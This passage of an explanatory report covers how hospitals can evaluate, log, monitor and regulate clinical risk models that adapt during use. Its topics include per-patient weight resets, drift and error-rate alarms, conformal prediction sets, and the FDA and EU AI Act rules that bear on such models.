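Once staff see the alerts, accuracy becomes a misleading measure. If a model correctly flags 30 patients and early treatment keeps ten of them off the ventilator, those ten look like false alarms. Reliably showing that patients do better takes a randomised trial. Lu and Nemati cite a study of a sepsis model called Composer in two emergency departments. After its introduction, treatment followed the guidelines more often and fewer patients died. But the study compared patients before and after the introduction, so it can't separate the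 model's effect from other changes in the same period.

A randomised trial is a poor way to choose between an adapted and an unadapted model. Suppose the adapted model gives two more true alerts per 1,000 patients, and early treatment prevents ventilation in a quarter of those cases. The ventilation rate would fall from 5.20% to 5.15%, and a trial would need about three million patients in each arm to detect the difference. It is more realistic to choose the version in silent trials, by net benefit and harm, and then randomise units or patients to alerts from that version or to usual care.

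### What the published experiments contained

The table covers the three methods that predict events such as death and ventilation from hospital records and that update the model or its output without using outcomes. It excludes the blood pressure methods.

| Part of the test | AdaTTT (Lu and Nemati) | TAMER (Zhu and colleagues) | AdapTable (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals absent from training | Two | None | None |
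| Same network with updates off | Unclear | One backbone, with inconsistent scores | Yes |
| Patients in order of arrival | Not needed with resets | No | No |
| Settings chosen without test outcomes | Yes, on source-hospital patients | Unclear for the update step size and number of experts | Yes for the competing methods, on a separate dataset |
| Comparison with recalibration or a small labelled sample | No | No | No |
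| Net benefit | No | No | No |
| Silent or randomised trial | No | No | No |

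## How can a hospital supervise a model that changes while in use?

Unlike a fixed model, a model that updates itself may give the same record a different risk an hour later. In the earlier worked example, the second patient's breathing rate and urea nitrogen fitted the source model exactly. Her predicted risk was 26.9% if the software had reset the weight and 30.2% if it had kept the previous patient's update. With an alert threshold of 30%, she would trigger an alert only if the software had kept that update.

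### Reconstructing an alert

Suppose a doctor asks a month later why that alert went off. If the hospital kept only the patient's record and the original weights, rerunning the model gives 26.9% and no alert. To reproduce the 30.2%, staff need the weight the model was using at the time, 1.2.

A hospital can store the weights after every update. If the encoder has 100,000 weights of four bytes each, one copy takes 0.4 megabytes, and the copies from a month with 20,000 predictions take 8 gigabytes, which is affordable. Alternatively, the hospital can store every input in order and replay the updates from the start. At Lu and Nemati's 0.29 seconds per step, replaying 20,000 single-step updates takes over an hour and a half. Replay also fails if one record is missing or out of order.

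The log has to contain the inputs as the model received them, because the hospital's database changes afterwards. A laboratory may correct a result, or the database may list a result that arrived at noon under the time of the blood draw, 10:00. Vent.io's 292 inputs take about a kilobyte per prediction, so there is little reason not to store them.

Adaptation can also change the reasons that software displays next to an alert. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, studied this on tissue images, using heatmaps marking the areas that most influenced each prediction. They compared 16 adaptation methods and an unadapted control on five networks, in 2,958 runs, and scored how closely each image's heatmap matched before and after adaptation (1 means no change). TENT scored 0.849 and CoTTA 0.900, while T3A and LAME,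 which do not change the network's weights, scored 1.000.

However, a stable heatmap did not mean that the model was sound. In 54 runs, the AUROC changed by less than 0.02 while the calibration error rose by more than 0.05. Of these runs, 51 used T3A or LAME, and checking only the ranking and the heatmaps would have missed the rise in calibration error in all 51.

### What resetting solves

If the software restores the original weights after every prediction, as AdaTTT does, no patient's predicted risk depends on earlier patients. The hospital can then reproduce any prediction from the original weights, the stored inputs and the update settings. Resetting also stops errors from accumulating. Updating, predicting and resetting together form a fixed procedure, so a hospital can test it once and expect the same procedure to run next year.

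AdaTTT hides measurements at random and adds random noise to copies of the patient's features, so two runs on the same record can give different risks. A patient near the threshold might trigger an alert in one run and not in the other. Storing the random seed makes the result reproducible, and computing the seed from the record itself would also make repeated runs agree.

Resetting the model also doesn't show whether an update improved the prediction. The software should therefore store the risk predicted without the update alongside the risk predicted with it, which takes one extra pass through the network. Staff can then see whether an alert would have occurred without the update. Once outcomes are known, the hospital can compare both predictions with what happened to each patient.

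A reset model can still get worse for the reasons that affect any model, such as a new laboratory test or treatment rule, so the hospital needs some way to notice when its predictions get worse.

### Alarms for a change in the data

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used data from 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals to test a monitor that doesn't need outcomes. Their model predicts every 24 hours whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor compares the model's predictions for recent patients with those for a reference group, using a statistical test based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. In simulated live use, the test ran every day on patients from the last 14 days. The best settings used 1,000 encounters and raised an alarm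 if the P value fell below 0.01.

| Change | Alarm? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, with larger shifts at younger ages |
| Men or women only | No |
| Admissions from nursing homes or acute care | Yes |
| Model built at community hospitals, used at academic ones | Yes |
| Model built at academic hospitals, used at community ones | No |
| Fewer BNP tests (a heart-failure marker) or D-dimer tests (a clotting marker) at one hospital | Yes |
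| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| April 2020, the first wave | Yes |

Subasri and colleagues found that the shifts the alarm detected came with a lower AUROC, a lower AUPRC or both. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, for example, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. But they don't report the rate of correct or false alarms, so a hospital can't tell from the study how often an alarm would be right.

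If nothing changes and the test is accurate, a daily test at a threshold of 0.01 raises a false alarm on about four days a year. These alarms would tend to fall on consecutive days, because consecutive 14-day windows share most of their patients. Sample size is another obstacle. San Diego has 276 intensive care encounters a month, so collecting 1,000 takes more than three and a half months.

The alarm can also give false positives and miss real errors. A flu season that brings in sicker patients changes the predicted risks even if they are all correct. A new rule to try nasal oxygen before a breathing tube can make the predictions wrong without changing the records they are based on, so the test would miss the error. If the model is adapting, its predictions can change while the patients stay the same, so the hospital should run this test on a frozen copy of the original model.

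Subasri and colleagues' method detects shifts without patient outcomes, but after an alarm they retrained the model on recent patients whose outcomes were known. They report that this raised the AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic. That figure is hard to believe, because it means the locked model scored at most 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

### Alarms for a rising error rate

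An alarm can also track the adapting model's errors directly. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built one that compares the model's average error since installation with its error at the source. Let $U$ be an upper limit on the source error, $L_t$ a lower limit on the average error after $t$ batches, and $\epsilon$ the deterioration the hospital will tolerate. The alarm goes off when

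$$L_t > U+\epsilon.$$

The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, a confidence interval that stays valid however often someone checks it. Schirmer and colleagues allow a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole period of use. A daily test at the 0.01 level doesn't cap that overall chance and will eventually give a false alarm.

The model's error is unknown without outcomes, so the software estimates a lower limit on it from the model's uncertainty, which is one minus the probability the model gives its most likely class. The software uses 1,000 labelled source cases to pick the uncertainty threshold that best separates wrong predictions from right ones. It picks a new threshold after each update because methods such as TENT make the model more confident whether or not it is right.

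Suppose the source error is 10% and 12% of source cases exceed the threshold, 7% with wrong predictions and 5% with right ones. At the new site, 30% of cases exceed it. If at most 5% are again uncertain but right, the error must be at least 25%. The general form is

$$\text{average error}\ \ge\ \text{share uncertain at the new site}-\text{share uncertain but right at the source}.$$

With 1,000 source cases, their formula adds a margin of about 6 points to the source error, and they allow 5 more. In the example, the alarm goes off once the lower limit passes 21%, which requires enough cases to bring the sampling margin around the 25% below 4 points.

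The bound requires that the new site's share of uncertain but correct predictions be no larger than the source's share of such predictions plus the new site's share of confident but wrong ones. Checking this requires labels from the new site. If a shift makes the model less confident in correct predictions, the estimated error will be too high.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm on images with four adaptation methods: TENT, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. On heavily corrupted photographs, where the error exceeded the limit, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every method. It also detected the rise in error on school portraits from later years, and it went off shortly after the researchers made TENT collapse by raising the step size. It never went off on unshifted photographs or on satellite pictures whose error stayed within the limit.

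For T3A and STAD, which adapt only the last layer, the uncertainty-based alarm did not go off under severe corruption until Schirmer and colleagues replaced uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class prototype. A hospital without labels would not have known that it needed a different measure. Schirmer and colleagues also warn that the delays may be too long where a late alarm does more harm than a false one.

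Rare events are harder to monitor. Suppose a ventilator model predicts "no ventilator" for everybody. Its error equals the event rate, which is 5.2% at the source hospital and 11.8% at another. With the same margins, the alarm goes off only when the error exceeds about 16%, so it would never go off, even though the model misses every ventilated patient. A useful alarm would have to measure errors among patients who have the event.

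Checking whether the alerts still catch enough patients requires only a few outcomes, and for ventilation within 24 hours these are known the next day. Suppose the alerts should catch 60% of patients who go on a ventilator but now catch 40%. A single planned check with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 37 ventilation events to detect this drop with 80% probability. At San Diego's 16 events a month, that takes a little over two months. Daily checks with a confidence sequence would need more events.

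### Abstaining instead of adapting

A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure, without changing its weights. Conformal prediction does this with a target error rate. The software returns a prediction set, a list of the outcomes it can't rule out. For death in hospital, the set can contain "survives", "dies", both or neither.

The software scores each possible outcome as one minus its predicted probability. It sets a threshold so that 90% of earlier patients' actual outcomes score at or below it. A new patient's set contains every outcome that scores at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and her predicted risk of death is 40%, "survives" scores 0.4 and "dies" scores 0.6, so her set contains both. With a threshold of 0.3, the set would be empty. If new patients resemble the earlier ones, about 90% of sets contain the true outcome, a share called the coverage.

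*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 106,488 stays from 82 eICU hospitals. The training patients, the patients used to set the threshold and the test patients came from different hospitals. The table shows the results, as percentages, for a model based on decision trees, with a target coverage of 90%.

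| Thresholds | Coverage, all patients | Coverage, patients who died | "Survives" | "Dies" | "Either" | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.5 | 15.5 | 93.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| One per outcome | 89.7 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 15.6 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| One per outcome and risk group | 90.0 | 90.8 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 63.7 | 0.0 |

With one threshold, overall coverage looked excellent, but the prediction sets missed about 84% of the patients who died. Between 8% and 11% of patients died, so a model that always answers "survives" would also be right about 90% of the time. The procedure from You and colleagues uses separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular recorded measurement, such as urine output. It covered 16.1% of deaths, hardly more than the single threshold did.

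A separate threshold for each outcome corrects the overall coverage of that outcome, but coverage can still differ between risk groups. The sets covered every death among the third of patients with the highest predicted risk and none among the third with the lowest. When each risk group also had its own thresholds, the sets covered 91% to 92% of deaths in all three groups, but the answer was "either" for 63.7% of patients. At the Boston hospital, with models tested on care units they hadn't seen, the sets covered 90.6% of deaths and the answer was "either" for 61.1% of patients.

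A doctor learns nothing from an answer of "either", so the method left almost two thirds of patients without a prediction. But it does show when the model is uncertain, whereas adaptation always returns a number. The two methods could be combined by also adapting the model to each earlier patient, resetting it after each one, and setting the thresholds on the adapted predictions. You et al. didn't test this combination.

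Coverage at a new hospital isn't guaranteed either. Averages over the test hospitals can hide failures, because coverage that is too low at one hospital offsets coverage that is too high at another. With logistic regression, the proposed procedure brought coverage 1.9 points closer to the target when You and colleagues pooled the hospitals, but only about 0.5 points closer when they evaluated each hospital separately. A different treatment rule would undermine the thresholds just as it undermines adaptation.

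Rescaling the predicted risks can also change the coverage of deaths. When You and colleagues divided every patient's predicted odds by four and set the thresholds again, the AUROC stayed the same and overall coverage barely moved, but coverage of deaths fell from 16.1% to 2.4%. Multiplying the odds by four instead raised coverage of deaths to 59.3%. A hospital that corrects a model for its event rate therefore has to check the coverage of deaths again.

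### The US rules

In the United States, a company that makes a significant change to an authorised medical device normally has to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for review again. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes in advance, and the company can then make them without a new submission. The FDA's recommendations for AI are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, finalised in December 2024, and in the August 2025 edition. They are not binding, and companies may meet the legal requirements in another way.

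A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make.
- The modification protocol covers how the company will develop, test and release them, including its data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

The description of the changes should also state whether software makes them automatically and whether they differ between sites or patients. This means per-patient updates aren't ruled out in principle.

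Vent.io's plan to retrain on four months of outcomes is close to what the FDA describes, because the company can test each new version before release. Updating the model for each patient and then resetting it is harder to classify. On one reading, the device never changes, because the original weights and the update procedure stay the same. The company would then validate the whole procedure like any fixed model and would need a plan only to alter it, for example by changing the number of steps. On the other reading, every update is a modification. The protocol would then have to explain how the company evaluates a model that exists for about a second and a half, with no outcomes to test it on.

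The guidance doesn't make clear which reading applies when software restores a model's weights after each prediction. The first reading matches how engineers would test the device, but a company would have to ask the FDA which one applies.

If the model keeps its updates from one patient to the next, the device clearly changes. The company would then have to show in advance that the model will stay safe through thousands of successive updates, none of them tested on outcomes. A National Law Review commentary on the 2024 guidance describes self-modifying software as a poor fit for the FDA's framework. Subasri and colleagues note that the rules for continual learning don't clearly define which parts of a clinical model may change after authorisation.

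### The EU rules

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, which a ventilator model probably would. These duties will apply to such devices from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original deadline was 2 August 2027, according to FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed it. That regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect on 27 July, according to FEDIL. Until the new deadline, the EU's medical device rules apply without these duties.

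Under Article 43 of the Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires limits on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A ventilator model that keeps its updates could create one, for example if its alerts lead doctors to order more blood tests and it then learns from those tests.

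Per-patient updating with a reset fits these provisions fairly well. The provider can describe the whole procedure in advance, and no patient's data affect the next patient's prediction through the weights. But the exemption covers changes in performance that the provider determined beforehand, and nobody knows how the updates will perform at a hospital with no outcome data. The Act also doesn't define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a model that resets after each patient.

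Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Neither article specifies whether the logs must be detailed enough to recompute a prediction. For a model that resets, recomputing a prediction requires the inputs, the random seed and the software version. A model that keeps its updates also requires its weights at the time of the prediction or a full replay of the earlier updates. A hospital should require this level of detail in its contract with the supplier, along with a longer storage period, because questions about a patient's care can come up years later.
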